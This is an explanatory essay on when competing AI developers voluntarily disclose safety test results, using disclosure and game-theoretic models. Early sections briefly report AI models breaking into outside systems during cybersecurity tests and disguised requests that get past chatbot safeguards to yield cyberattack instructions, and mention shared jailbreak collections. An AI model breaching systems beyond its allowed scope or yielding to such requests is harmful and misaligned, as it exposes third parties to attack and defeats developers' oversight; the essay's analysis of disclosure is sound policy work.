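# When competing firms voluntarily disclose safety information: complementary safety effort, customers and talent

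## What firms can disclose, to whom, and what complementarity means

A firm makes a voluntary safety disclosure when it tells customers, rivals or the public what it has learned about the dangers of its product without being legally required to. Economists have studied such disclosure since the early 1980s, mostly in cases where sellers know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. In related work, they study when competing firms pool what they know about demand or costs. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) must now often decide whether to disclose, because they test their models for dangerous behaviour before release and their competitors build very similar products.

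Suppose a developer tests a new chatbot and finds that a certain kind of disguised request gets past the safeguards and produces instructions for a cyberattack. Competitors train their models in much the same way, so their products probably have the same weakness. The developer can publish the result, tell only its competitors, or stay silent. Publishing warns everyone, but it also shows attackers which weakness to exploit and may make the developer look more careless than its competitors. A private warning lets competitors fix their products using testing the developer paid for. Staying silent avoids worrying customers until somebody else finds the weakness.

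Something close to this happened in 2026. In May, AI models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests by Irregular, a tester that several developers use. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told the affected developers in late July, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google then informed the public separately over seven weeks, with Google last. OpenAI traced its incidents to a misconfigured test environment in which the models had live internet access although their instructions described a simulation. Irregular has since confirmed that all four firms' breaches were one issue. Anyone who followed the announcements one at a time would have counted four models out of control, and Constantin points out that a single faulty set-up at one supplier gives a different impression.

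### Three kinds of safety information

Some results concern one firm's product alone, such as how often its safeguards fail on a standard set of dangerous requests. Economists call this private-value information. Common-value information concerns a condition that all the firms share, such as the faulty test environment or an attack that works on every model trained in the usual way. Vives (2006), in *Information Sharing*, draws the same distinction between shocks to one firm and shocks to a whole industry, and treats firms' incentives to share as depending on it and on how they compete. Customers may not see this distinction in safety results, so a firm that publishes a common hazard on its own risks being blamed for a defect in every firm's product.

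A remedy is different again, because a competitor can use it directly. A rival that learns of the disguised requests knows it has a problem, but it still has to find a solution unless the firm also shares a filter that blocks them. A firm that shares a remedy may therefore also be giving away a selling point.

A single test can show how badly a firm's own model fails, that the attack probably works on other firms' models, and how to stop it. The firm can disclose each of these findings separately. In December 2026, two direct competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, did roughly this with a hazard outside their own products. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*, the companies alerted the US government, made the existence of the weaknesses public and urged other firms to adopt known countermeasures, but withheld their testing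 methods.

### Three audiences

When a firm discloses a safety result, that can change what customers buy or what they will pay. Rivals can use the result to improve their own products or to advertise against the firm. Current employees often know the result already and notice whether the firm admits it, whereas people considering a job at the firm see only what it has made public. Firms can also share results with governments. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry-supported non-profit, describes developers informally briefing agencies on preliminary findings from their own tests.

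Publishing a result informs all of these people at once, but it also informs attackers, which is the usual reason for telling only rivals. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of how to release AI models, describes this problem in software security, where disclosing a flaw gives attackers something to reverse-engineer, while the update protects only the users who install it. The study adds that secrecy helps less as AI makes flaws easier to find, since attackers will then find them even without disclosure. Evaluators have to make the same choice. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the outside tester Transluce gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities that have a feasible fix, and it puts most problems of model behaviour in a separate category.

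AI developers already have a channel for sharing safety information only with rivals. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* set out its terms in March 2025, restricting the exchange to member firms and covering vulnerabilities, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged improved safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), so they share remedies as well as hazards.

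Developers differ considerably in whom they promise to inform. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve companies, and scores for openness about evaluation results ranged from 0 to 77 per cent. Anthropic scored highest by committing to inform its staff, its board and government, and to give the public a summary. Microsoft, at 64 per cent, committed to publishing its models' capabilities and limitations and seemed to share much of the detail about safeguards with the Forum. Google DeepMind, at 43 per cent, aimed to tell government authorities about serious cases but did not commit to publishing evaluation results. Actual disclosure falls short of some of these promises. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only 4 of 13 companies both tested for risks before release and reported the results at release.

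### Verifiable results, equilibrium and reciprocity

A result is verifiable if the audience can check it, so that the firm can withhold it but cannot falsify it. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) use the same rule that economists have worked with since 1981, under which the informed party may make any true statement, however vague. Suppose a chatbot's safeguards fail on 3 per cent of dangerous requests. The firm can prove that the rate is 3 per cent, prove only that it is below 10 per cent, or say nothing, but it cannot prove that the rate is below 2 per cent. The audience knows these rules and draws conclusions from vagueness and silence as well as from numbers.

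Claims that nobody can check convey much less information. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, model firms that report private information to an intermediary, which then recommends a price to each. When the private information concerns costs, no such scheme can change what the firms do, whatever the spread of costs, because any scheme that moved prices would leave at least one firm unwilling to report truthfully. Dai and Merotto also distinguish firms that commit to sharing before they learn anything from firms that decide once they know. A developer that already has a bad test result can no longer commit in advance to sharing it.

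To predict what firms will do, economists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices and beliefs in which no firm would gain by changing only its own choice. The definition includes beliefs because what a firm loses by not disclosing depends on what customers infer from its silence. An equilibrium can be bad for every firm, and a market can have several equilibria.

Disclosure is unilateral when a firm shares information without asking for anything in return. OpenAI did this in September 2026 when it made six safety incidents public (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Under reciprocal sharing, a firm that withholds its results loses access to the other firms' results. Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, calls this quid pro quo and found it in ordinary industries. Of the 64 trade associations surveyed, 24 ran an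 information exchange, and eight of those gave the pooled figures only to participants. In Kirby's model of such a pool, firms share estimates of demand. It is an equilibrium for no firm to share, because a firm that contributes alone gets back only its own estimate. If production costs rise steeply enough with output, it is also an equilibrium for every firm to share, and every firm prefers this outcome.

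If anyone may read the pool, firms can free ride by using what others disclose while disclosing nothing. Vives (1990), in *Trade Association Disclosure Rules, Incentives to Share Information, and Welfare*, found that open access removes the incentive to share, while excluding firms that do not share preserves it. The result applies to markets in which no single firm can move the total, which describes AI poorly, but the free-riding problem does not depend on firm size. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement, as announced, is only partly reciprocal because it ties access to membership, not to what a member contributes.

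### Externality and complementarity

People often confuse whether a firm profits when its rivals become safer with whether safer rivals give it a reason to spend more on its own safety.

Let V(x, y) be a firm's profit when it chooses safety effort x (money, time or sales given up to make the product less dangerous) and its rivals choose y. An externality is the effect of one firm's action on another firm's profit. Here it is positive if the firm's profit rises with its rivals' effort (∂V/∂y > 0) and negative if profit falls. Efforts are strategic complements if more effort by rivals raises the firm's gain from a little more effort of its own (∂²V/∂x∂y > 0), and strategic substitutes if it lowers that gain. These definitions come from *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988), which is about unemployment, but they apply directly to safety effort.

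Safety effort can have a positive externality without complementarity. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an accident at either of two firms, A and B, frightens customers away from both. High effort lowers a firm's own profit by 1 and raises the other firm's profit by 3. Each cell gives A's profit and then B's.

| | B: low effort | B: high effort |
|---|---|---|
| **A: low effort** | 4, 4 | 7, 3 |
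| **A: high effort** | 3, 7 | 6, 6 |

B's high effort raises A's payoff by 3 whether A's effort is high or low. It doesn't change A's decision, because high effort lowers A's payoff by 1 whatever B does. Both firms therefore choose low effort and earn 4 each, although each would earn 6 if both chose high effort.

Now suppose that customers compare the two products, and that high effort costs 3. If only one firm makes the effort, it gains business worth 2 and the other loses business worth 5. The loss is larger than the gain because some of the second firm's customers leave the market instead of switching. If both firms make the effort, both pay the cost and neither gains customers.

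| | B: low effort | B: high effort |
|---|---|---|
| **A: low effort** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A: high effort** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

These efforts are complements because high effort lowers A's payoff by 1 when B makes low effort but raises it by 2 when B makes high effort. The externality is negative because A earns less when B makes high effort, whichever effort A chooses. There are two equilibria, one in which both firms make low effort and one in which both make high effort. The firms prefer the low-effort equilibrium, which is less safe, though customers may well disagree. Cooper and John show that firms prefer the equilibrium with the lower action whenever externalities are negative.

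This difference determines whether disclosure is profitable. Suppose both firms start at low effort, and A discovers a repair that fits only B's design and would cut B's cost of high effort by 2. If A shares the repair, B switches to high effort in both examples. In the example without complementarity, where accidents frighten all customers, A's profit rises from 4 to 7 with no change in its own effort, so A should share the repair. In the example with complementarity, where customers compare the firms, A has to raise its effort too and its profit falls from 6 to 3, so A should keep quiet. Complementary effort strengthens the case for disclosure only if rivals' effort also benefits the firm that discloses.

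The separation is visible in Dai and Merotto's profit function, which without private information is (α + ρR − a/2)a + βR, where a is the firm's own action and R is the sum of its rivals' actions. The firm's best choice is a = α + ρR. This choice depends on ρ, which governs complementarity, but not on β, a direct effect of rivals' actions on profit. The whole externality is ρa + β, so if β is sufficiently negative, rivals' actions lower the firm's profit even when the actions are complements, as in the second table. Setting ρ to zero and β above zero gives the accident example.

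Part of the confusion comes from the standard models of competition between similar goods, where the two signs move together. As Potters and Suetens (2009) observe in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, prices in these models are complements with a positive externality, and quantities are substitutes with a negative one. They built laboratory games for all four combinations by relabeling each player's action as its opposite, which flips the sign of the externality but leaves the complementarity unchanged. For example, if the action in the table where customers compare is called "cutting corners" instead of "safety effort", each firm now benefits from more of the other's action, though no incentive has changed. A claim about the sign of an externality therefore means little unless it names the action. Potters and Suetens also note that complementarity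 always involves some externality, since a rival's action cannot change the return on a firm's effort without affecting the firm's profit at some level of effort. But an externality can exist without complementarity, as the accident example shows.

### Four views and the questions that divide them

Views differ on what the developer with the disguised-request problem will do. One is that it will publish, because customers treat silence as bad news, so even a firm with a middling result would rather disclose it than be taken for the worst. This reasoning is called unraveling. Another is that the developer will at least tell its rivals, because their extra safety effort benefits it and raises the return on its own effort. A more pessimistic view is that competition for customers and staff makes silence each firm's best choice, even where all of them would do better if all disclosed. Those who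 favour rules or an outside body think that firms will not disclose reliably on their own, so someone has to require disclosure, check it or run the exchange.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Firms' safety efforts may be complements, so that each firm takes more care when the others do, or each may relax when the others take care. Customers may reward a firm that admits a weakness, or they may leave for a competitor that has kept quiet about the same one. Engineers and researchers may prefer a candid employer, but rivals may also use its disclosures to decide whom to hire, and it is unclear which effect is larger. Outsiders may be unable to trust a disclosed result, because the firm usually chose the test, ran it and decided what to leave out.

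## The view that silence gives firms away

The most optimistic view of voluntary disclosure is that customers can cause it just by distrusting firms that stay silent. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved that under certain conditions this distrust is enough to make firms disclose everything.

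### The argument step by step

Suppose a chatbot has one of five equally likely safety levels, which make it worth 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 to a customer. The developer knows the level from its tests and can prove it at no cost. Customers pay what they expect the product to be worth. If all developers stayed silent, customers would pay the average, 30, and a developer at 40 or 50 would do better to publish. Customers would then infer that a silent developer was at one of the three lower levels and pay only 20, and the same reasoning would apply again.

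| Levels that stay silent | What customers pay a silent developer | Levels that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 40, 50 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 10, 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | none |

These are steps in people's reasoning, and the market does not have to go through them one at a time. Only the last row is an equilibrium. The developer at 20 publishes its poor result because customers would otherwise assume it was the worst developer, and the developer at 10 earns the same whether it publishes or not.

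A developer might try to conceal its quality with a statement that is true but vague. Grossman's example is a seller of boxed apples who writes "at least six" on the box. Customers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". They would likewise read "our safeguards fail on at most 10 per cent of dangerous requests" as a failure rate of 10 per cent. If two firms of different quality made the same statement, customers would pay both the same price, somewhere between what the two products are worth, and the better firm would gain by proving its exact quality.

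In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but cannot falsify them. The buyer, who decides how much to buy, responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is as unfavourable as possible. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything that matters to the purchase.

Grossman deliberately assumed conditions unfavorable to disclosure. The seller is a monopolist who deals with each customer once, and customers cannot warn one another, yet the seller still cannot mislead them. Customers only need to know that the seller could have disclosed, not how past silences turned out, which helps when the product is new. Grossman concluded that a law requiring disclosure adds nothing where disclosure is free, but advised "extreme caution" about extending that conclusion to cases where disclosure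 is costly.

### What the argument assumes

Full disclosure follows if all of these conditions hold:

- The firm has a result, and customers know that it has one.
- Customers can check whatever the firm discloses, so it cannot lie.
- Disclosure is free, which also means that rivals and attackers do the firm no harm with what they learn.
- Customers agree on which results are better, and the firm always earns more when they think better of its product.
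- Customers notice silence and know what the firm could have disclosed.
- Customers take in the whole disclosure and read it correctly.
- Customers can respond to small differences in quality by paying or buying slightly more.
- The product's quality is already fixed when the firm decides what to disclose.

Whether buyers notice silence has to be tested with experiments and field studies, but the theory already suggests why they might not. Grossman remarks that a buyer who cares about a few specific features can ask about them, but a house has so many possible defects that a buyer may not know what to ask. Customers of AI developers often have the same problem. Someone who has never heard of disguised requests, for example, will not notice that a developer has published nothing about them.

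Limited attention also lets firms hide bad results, even from sceptical customers. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data. The seller reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer correctly assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If a developer has fifty test results and its customers will read only five, it can withhold the other forty-five without looking worse than a competitor that does the same.

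Many customers also face a choice with few options, such as whether to adopt a chatbot at all. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) shows that firms can then disclose much less. In one example, quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer takes the full package if expected quality is at least 0.75, and the seller profits only if the buyer takes it. Suppose every seller above 0.5 proves only that it is above 0.5. Their average quality is exactly 0.75, so the buyer accepts. A seller at 0.6 makes a sale it would have lost by disclosing its exact quality. A seller at 0.9 could prove more but has no reason to, because it makes the sale anyway. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium here, so customers' suspicion could produce either outcome.

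### When disclosure has a cost

Verrecchia added a fixed disclosure cost to the model in 1983. For a developer, that cost could be the harm attackers do by exploiting a published weakness, or the business it loses when a rival copies a published fix.

Let quality be uniform on 0 to 1, so that every value in that range is equally likely, let customers pay expected quality, and let disclosure cost c. If firms below some threshold t stay silent, their average quality is t/2, and customers pay a silent firm that amount. A firm exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

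t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

At a disclosure cost of 0.1, therefore, 20 per cent of firms stay silent, and at a cost of 0.3, 60 per cent do. At 0.5 or above, no firm discloses. Unraveling stops at the threshold because a firm there would gain only c by separating itself from the silent group, which equals the cost of disclosure.

Customers know that silent firms are worse than the rest, so they are not deceived on average. But when c is 0.3, they cannot tell a silent firm at 0.55 from one at 0.05, and if the products are dangerous, that may be the difference they most need to know about.

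Disclosure in this model also leaves firms as a group worse off. Customers pay 0.5 on average however many firms disclose, so disclosure only adds a cost, which averages 0.08 per firm when c is 0.1 and 0.12 when c is 0.3. Before learning their results, firms would all agree to stay silent if they could hold each other to it, but without a binding agreement the firms with better results disclose.

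The effect of a given cost depends on how much customers learn from the test. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises Verrecchia's later result that more precise information lowers the threshold because withholding it hurts the firm more. Similarly, in the uniform case, if quality ranged from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, a cost of 0.3 would still put the threshold at 0.6, but only 30 per cent of firms would fall below it. Better safety tests could therefore lead more firms to disclose even if c stayed the same, provided the tests reveal larger differences between products.

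### When the firm may have no result

Another weakness Milgrom identified is that the argument requires customers to be able to verify a firm's claim to have reported everything it knows. He suggested relaxing this requirement by making the amount of data random and unverifiable. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) analysed a simple case in which the firm has a result with probability p and otherwise has nothing to disclose. The firm can prove what its result is if it has one, but cannot prove that it has none.

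Suppose again that quality is uniform on 0 to 1, and that disclosure is free. Firms without a result make up a share 1 − p of the total and have an average quality of 1/2. Firms with a result below t also stay silent. They make up a share pt and have an average quality of t/2. Customers cannot separate the two groups, so they pay every silent firm the overall average:

[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

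A firm whose result is exactly t is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so this average must equal t. Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = [√(1 − p) − (1 − p)]/p.

The share of all firms that stay silent, (1 − p) + pt, then works out at √(1 − p).

| Chance that a firm has a result (p) | Threshold below which it hides the result (t) | Share of all firms that are silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding a result |
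|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

For safety tests, this means an outsider cannot tell whether a silent firm has not tested or is hiding its results. When half of firms have results, a firm that finds its quality is 0.1 can stay silent and receive 0.41, because customers think it may never have tested. Firms that have not tested lose out, since they also receive 0.41 for products worth 0.5 on average. The problem shrinks slowly as testing spreads, and even when 99 per cent of firms have results, 9 per cent of those firms hide them.

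Real disclosures leave the same doubt. Most companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index did not report any pre-release risk tests when they released their models, and customers may be unable to tell whether a silent company skipped the tests or disliked the results. The value of p also varies by danger. Customers can reasonably assume that a large developer has tested for a familiar danger, so silence about it looks bad. Few outsiders would expect the developer to have tested for a newly discovered kind of disguised request, so it can hide that result more easily.

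The model takes p as given. In practice a firm can choose not to test, which matters once a rule requires it to disclose whatever it finds.

### When disclosure costs differ between firms

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines these two obstacles in one model. Each firm knows its own disclosure cost, while customers know only how costs vary across firms. If every firm has the same cost, this is Verrecchia's model. If the cost is zero for some firms and infinite for the others, it is the model of Dye and of Jung and Kwon, with an infinite cost representing a firm that has no result to disclose.

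They find that full disclosure is an equilibrium exactly when no firm's disclosure cost exceeds the difference in value between its product and the worst possible product. A fixed cost fails this condition in the uniform case, because firms near the bottom are barely better than the worst. A cost that rises with quality can satisfy it. Suppose disclosure costs each firm 30 per cent of its quality, perhaps because the best firms have the most for rivals to copy. A firm of quality q keeps 0.7q if it discloses, but would earn only q/2 as the best of the silent firms, so every firm discloses. The average cost is 0.15. If every firm faced a fixed cost of 0.15 instead, 30 per cent of them would stay silent.

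If disclosure costs a firm 60 per cent of its quality, q, full disclosure and complete silence are both equilibria. When customers assume the worst of any silent firm, every firm discloses because it would rather keep 0.4q than earn nothing. When no firm discloses, customers pay 0.5 for a product of unknown quality, and even the best firm stays silent because it would keep only 0.4 by disclosing.

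Full disclosure can also survive a fixed cost if terrible products are common enough. Bertomeu and colleagues show this with a Laplace distribution, in which extreme values are more common than in a normal bell curve. In their example, firms below any threshold are on average at least 1 unit worse than the firm at the threshold. Disclosing is therefore worth at least 1 to that firm, so every firm discloses if the cost is below 1. Safety might be distributed this way, since a product's worst failures can be far worse than its ordinary ones, and that would favour the unraveling view.

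Their answer to which equilibrium will occur is less favourable to the unraveling view. They test an equilibrium by asking whether firms could persuade customers to interpret silence more kindly. Suppose customers treat silence as proof of the worst quality, and some firms propose a more generous interpretation. If the firms that would gain from it are, on average, as good as it implies, customers have no reason to reject it. Full disclosure fails this test whenever an equilibrium with partial disclosure also exists. In those cases, the unraveling view depends on customers keeping a harsh interpretation that firms could credibly persuade them to drop.

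Bertomeu and colleagues also fitted their model to 19,060 yearly observations of companies that could choose to publish an earnings forecast. Many companies published bad forecasts, which a single threshold cannot explain. The estimated disclosure cost averaged 1.77, with a standard deviation of 4.04, both measured in standard deviations of earnings. Under the normal distribution they assume, about a third of companies would have had a negative cost, meaning that disclosure benefited them apart from what investors concluded about earnings. These are financial forecasts, and the estimates assume that costs are unrelated to earnings. Still, they suggest that when a developer publishes a bad safety result, customers' suspicion of silence may have had little to do with the decision.

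### When customers misread disclosures

Safety reports are hard to read. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, find that firms can disclose more when customers are likely to misunderstand what they disclose. In their model, a firm pays a fixed cost to disclose its quality, and the audience sees that quality with a random error. Because the audience can't tell the firm's exact quality, the firm's price partly reflects the average quality of all firms that disclose. This helps the weakest of them, which customers may confuse with better firms.

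In an extreme version of the uniform case, reports are so confusing that customers learn only whether a firm has published one. If firms above t publish, customers pay (1 + t)/2 to a firm that publishes and t/2 to one that does not. The difference is 1/2 whatever t is, so every firm publishes as long as the cost is below 0.5. At a cost of 0.3, 60 per cent of firms stayed silent when reports were clear. With confusing reports they all publish, but customers learn nothing from the disclosure.

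Bertomeu and colleagues mostly study less extreme noise and normally distributed quality. They find that full disclosure is the only equilibrium below a critical cost, for example when the cost and the typical error both equal one standard deviation of quality. Above the critical cost there are two equilibria, one in which many firms disclose and one in which fewer do. A higher cost reduces disclosure in the equilibrium where fewer disclose, but increases it in the other, because firms will pay a high cost only if silence would look terrible, and that requires nearly everyone else to disclose. Bertomeu and colleagues exclude full disclosure above the critical cost when only limitless suspicion of silent firms sustains it. If they allowed it, full and partial disclosure would both be equilibria there.

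Some of this depends on quality having no lower or upper limit. If quality has both limits, no firm discloses when the cost is high enough. Noise also encourages disclosure when disclosure is free but some firms have no result, although some firms with bad results still hide them. If disclosure is also costly and almost every firm has a result, there are at least three equilibria over a range of costs. Two industries with the same costs and tests could therefore disclose very different amounts because their customers interpret silence differently.

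### The reply from practice

Defenders of the unraveling view can answer that these obstacles shrink over time. Developers release new models often, so customers have repeated chances to notice who publishes results. Grossman assumed a single sale because a seller with no future dealings has the most to gain from misleading people. The cost of disclosing a safety result may also fall over time, since attackers and rivals can do less with a weakness that the developer has already repaired. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on the model, suggests that falling costs could help explain why companies delay reporting accounting numbers, because the threshold for disclosure falls with the cost. A safety result delayed for this reason still informs customers, but it does not protect those who used the product in the meantime.

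Standard report formats should help too. If every developer fills in the same form, reports take less work to prepare and blanks are easy to see. Customers also have better reason to believe that the developer ran the test, which raises p. When the form determines which results appear, a developer can no longer use up its customers' limited attention on its five best results.

The formulas show roughly how much this could achieve. In the uniform case, cutting the cost from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the silent share from 60 to 20 per cent when every firm has a result. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the threshold from 0.41 to 0.24 when disclosure is free. But real developers face both obstacles at once, and their effects add up. With a cost of 0.1 and p at 0.9, the threshold is about 0.35, so roughly a third of the firms that have a result still hide it.

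Clearer formats can also discourage disclosure, because weak firms gain less from being confused with better ones when customers read reports more accurately. Bertomeu and colleagues find that, in the equilibrium where fewer firms disclose, reducing noise reduces disclosure further, although customers learn more from each remaining report. A standard form also makes a report easier to write, but it doesn't stop a rival from copying the remedy the report describes or using the results to win over the developer's customers.

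## The view that complementary safety effort makes disclosure pay

In the unraveling argument, customers push firms to disclose, and rivals matter only because they might use what they learn. A more cooperative view holds that a firm can profit from what its rivals do with its results. Suppose the developer that discovered the disguised requests tells its competitors, and they start filtering such requests too. The developer benefits because there are then fewer accidents to frighten customers away from chatbots in general. Its own filter may also become more useful. The filter prevents little harm while attackers can move to a competitor's chatbot that still has the weakness, and it prevents more once all the competitors have fixed it.

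Calmer customers are a positive externality, but complementarity between firms' safety efforts is the more useful test of whether disclosure pays. A small model can separate the two and show how each affects disclosure.

### A model of complementary effort

Two firms choose how much safety effort to make. Firm i, whose rival is firm j, earns

(tᵢ + q sⱼ)sᵢ − sᵢ²/2 + b sⱼ.

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the two firms' efforts, and tᵢ is what firm i's test shows about the return on its effort. The number q measures complementarity, and b is the direct externality, which is the effect of the rival's effort on firm i's profit regardless of what firm i does. Because t reflects the return on effort rather than the quality of the product, a test that finds a serious weakness and a filter that would fix it gives a high t. A test that finds nothing worth fixing, or only problems that no one can fix, gives a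 low t.

The model is an illustration and does not describe any measured industry. It belongs to a family of investment games from Dai and Merotto's 2026 study of communication through an intermediary. In their example, firms invest in adopting a new technology and benefit from one another's investments. Their formula becomes the one above when there are two firms and tᵢ equals (1 − q) times firm i's productivity.

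One more unit of effort brings firm i tᵢ + q sⱼ and costs it sᵢ, so it stops where sᵢ = tᵢ + q sⱼ. The rival does the same, which gives sⱼ = tⱼ + q sᵢ. Putting the second equation into the first gives

sᵢ = (tᵢ + q tⱼ)/(1 − q²),

provided q is less than 1. Firm i's profit is then sᵢ²/2 + b sⱼ. The externality b does not affect either firm's effort, because neither firm controls the other's.

If firm 1 convinces firm 2 that t₁ is one unit higher, firm 2 raises its effort by q/(1 − q²). When q is zero, firm 2 doesn't react to news about firm 1's product, so firm 1 has no reason to publish or hide it.

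### What the firm wants its rival to believe

Suppose q is 0.5 and both firms know that t₂ is 3. Firm 1's test shows whether t₁ is 1 or 3. Firm 2 knows that firm 1 has run the test, and firm 1 can prove the result at no cost. The table shows what firm 1 would earn if firm 2 believed the true value of t₁ and if it believed the other value.

| Firm 1's true result | What firm 2 believes | Firm 2's effort | Firm 1's effort | Firm 1's profit |
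|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.67 | 3.33 | 5.56 + 4.67b |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 + 6b |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 + 6b |
| 3 | 1 | 4.67 | 5.33 | 14.22 + 4.67b |

A firm with the low result would gain 2.44 + 1.33b by passing for a firm with the high result, so it wants to do so if b is above −1.83. A firm with the high result wants to pass for one with the low result only if b is below −2.83. Both limits are negative because one more unit of firm 2's effort changes firm 1's profit by q s₁ + b, and the benefit through q s₁ outweighs the harm from b unless b is quite negative.

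What silence means therefore depends on b:

- If b is above −1.83, firm 1 would like its rival to believe that effort pays well, whatever the test showed. Firm 2 reads silence as the low result, so a firm with the high result proves it.
- If b lies between −2.83 and −1.83, firm 1 does best when its rival knows the truth. Firm 2 can read silence either way without giving firm 1 a reason to hide anything.
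- If b is below −2.83, rivals' safety hurts so much that firm 1 would always like its rival to believe effort pays badly. Firm 2 reads silence as the high result, and a firm with the low result proves it.

Full disclosure is an equilibrium in all three cases, and never disclosing is not. If the two results were equally likely and firm 1 never disclosed, firm 2 would expect a t₁ of 2 and make an effort of 5.33. When b is zero, firm 1 would then earn 16.06 by staying silent about a high result and 18 by disclosing it. For any other b, firm 1 would also gain by disclosing at least one of the two results.

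In the earlier example where customers compared two firms, the firm that discovered a repair for its rival's product did better to keep quiet because the rival did not know that a repair existed. Here firm 2 knows that a result exists and draws its own conclusion from silence. When b is below −2.83, however, a firm with the high result gains nothing by disclosing it, so even a tiny disclosure cost would keep the firm silent.

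### Results about a shared hazard

So far firm 1's test has concerned only its own product. The disguised requests probably work on every chatbot, which makes them a common-value result. To represent this, suppose both firms have the same return on effort, t, and only firm 1 has tested and knows whether t is 1 or 3. Each firm's effort after disclosure is t/(1 − q), which is 2 or 6 when q is 0.5. The news now changes firm 2's effort by 4 instead of 1.33, because firm 2 learns about its own product as well as firm 1's plans. The limits on b shift to −1.5 and −2.5, and full disclosure is still an equilibrium whether b is above, below or between them.

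With strategic substitutes, firms may not disclose what they learn. Let q be −0.5, so that each firm makes less effort when the other makes more, and let b be 0.67. After disclosure, both firms make an effort of 0.67 if t is 1 and 2 if t is 3. A firm that has found a 1 wants its rival to make more effort, so it would like the rival to think it has found a 3. A firm that has found a 3 makes a lot of effort, which is less profitable when its rival also makes effort, so it would like the rival to think it has found a 1. Whatever the rival infers from silence, at least one of these firms gains by staying silent. If the two results are equally likely, firm 1 hides either one, earning 0.94 instead of 0.67 when t is 1 and 3.61 instead of 3.33 when t is 3.

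When safety efforts are substitutes, this problem does not arise if the result concerns only firm 1's product. News of a high t₁ then leads the rival to cut its effort, which benefits firm 1 most when t₁ is high. Complementarity therefore matters most for results about shared hazards. Other firms also need these results most, because they may unknowingly be selling products with the same defect.

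### The general theorems

Economists have proved much more general versions of this argument. They differ mainly in what they assume about the externality.

*Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) models firms that can make certifiable statements before they compete, and gives conditions under which the firms reveal everything. In one example, firms sell identical goods, and each knows its own costs but not its competitors'. A firm earns less if its competitors think its costs are high, because they then produce more. Competitors therefore take silence as a sign of high costs, so firms with lower costs prove what their costs are.

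Van Zandt and Vives (2007), in *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities*, study complementary actions directly. They assume that a firm's return on effort rises with its rivals' effort and with every firm's test result, and that a higher result never makes a firm expect lower results from its rivals. There is then a highest and a lowest equilibrium, and in both, firms with higher results put in more effort. If rivals' effort always helps a firm, or always harms it, full disclosure is an equilibrium, because a firm wants its rivals to believe the same thing whatever its test shows.

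The core model doesn't always satisfy that last condition. When b is −2.2, an extra unit of firm 2's effort lowers firm 1's payoff by about 0.53 if firm 1's result is low and raises it by 0.8 if the result is high. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) covers such cases using the worst-case type. A firm's type is its private information, which here is its test result. Among all the types that could have made a certain statement, or could have stayed silent, the worst-case type is one that none of the others would want to imitate. If rivals attribute every vague statement to the worst-case type, a firm never gains by being vague. In the core model, the worst-case type of a silent firm is the low result when b is above −1.83, the high result when b is below −2.83, and either result when b is between those values.

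A worst-case type can fail to exist only if the types' wishes to pass for one another form a cycle, as they did with substitutes and a shared hazard. Hagenbach and colleagues show that there is no cycle if the gain from passing for a higher type increases with the firm's true type. In the core model, firm 2 works harder if it believes the other firm's result is 3 rather than 1. The extra effort is worth 2.44 + 1.33b to a firm with the low result and 3.78 + 1.33b to a firm with the high one. Since the second amount is always larger, a firm with the high result never wants to pass for low when a firm with the low result wants to pass for high.

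For games with complementary actions, their theorem requires independent results, profits that vary smoothly with effort, and efforts that never reach an upper or lower limit. A firm with a higher result must value its rivals' effort at least as much as a firm with a lower result. The core model meets these conditions for any b, as long as effort stays strictly between its limits.

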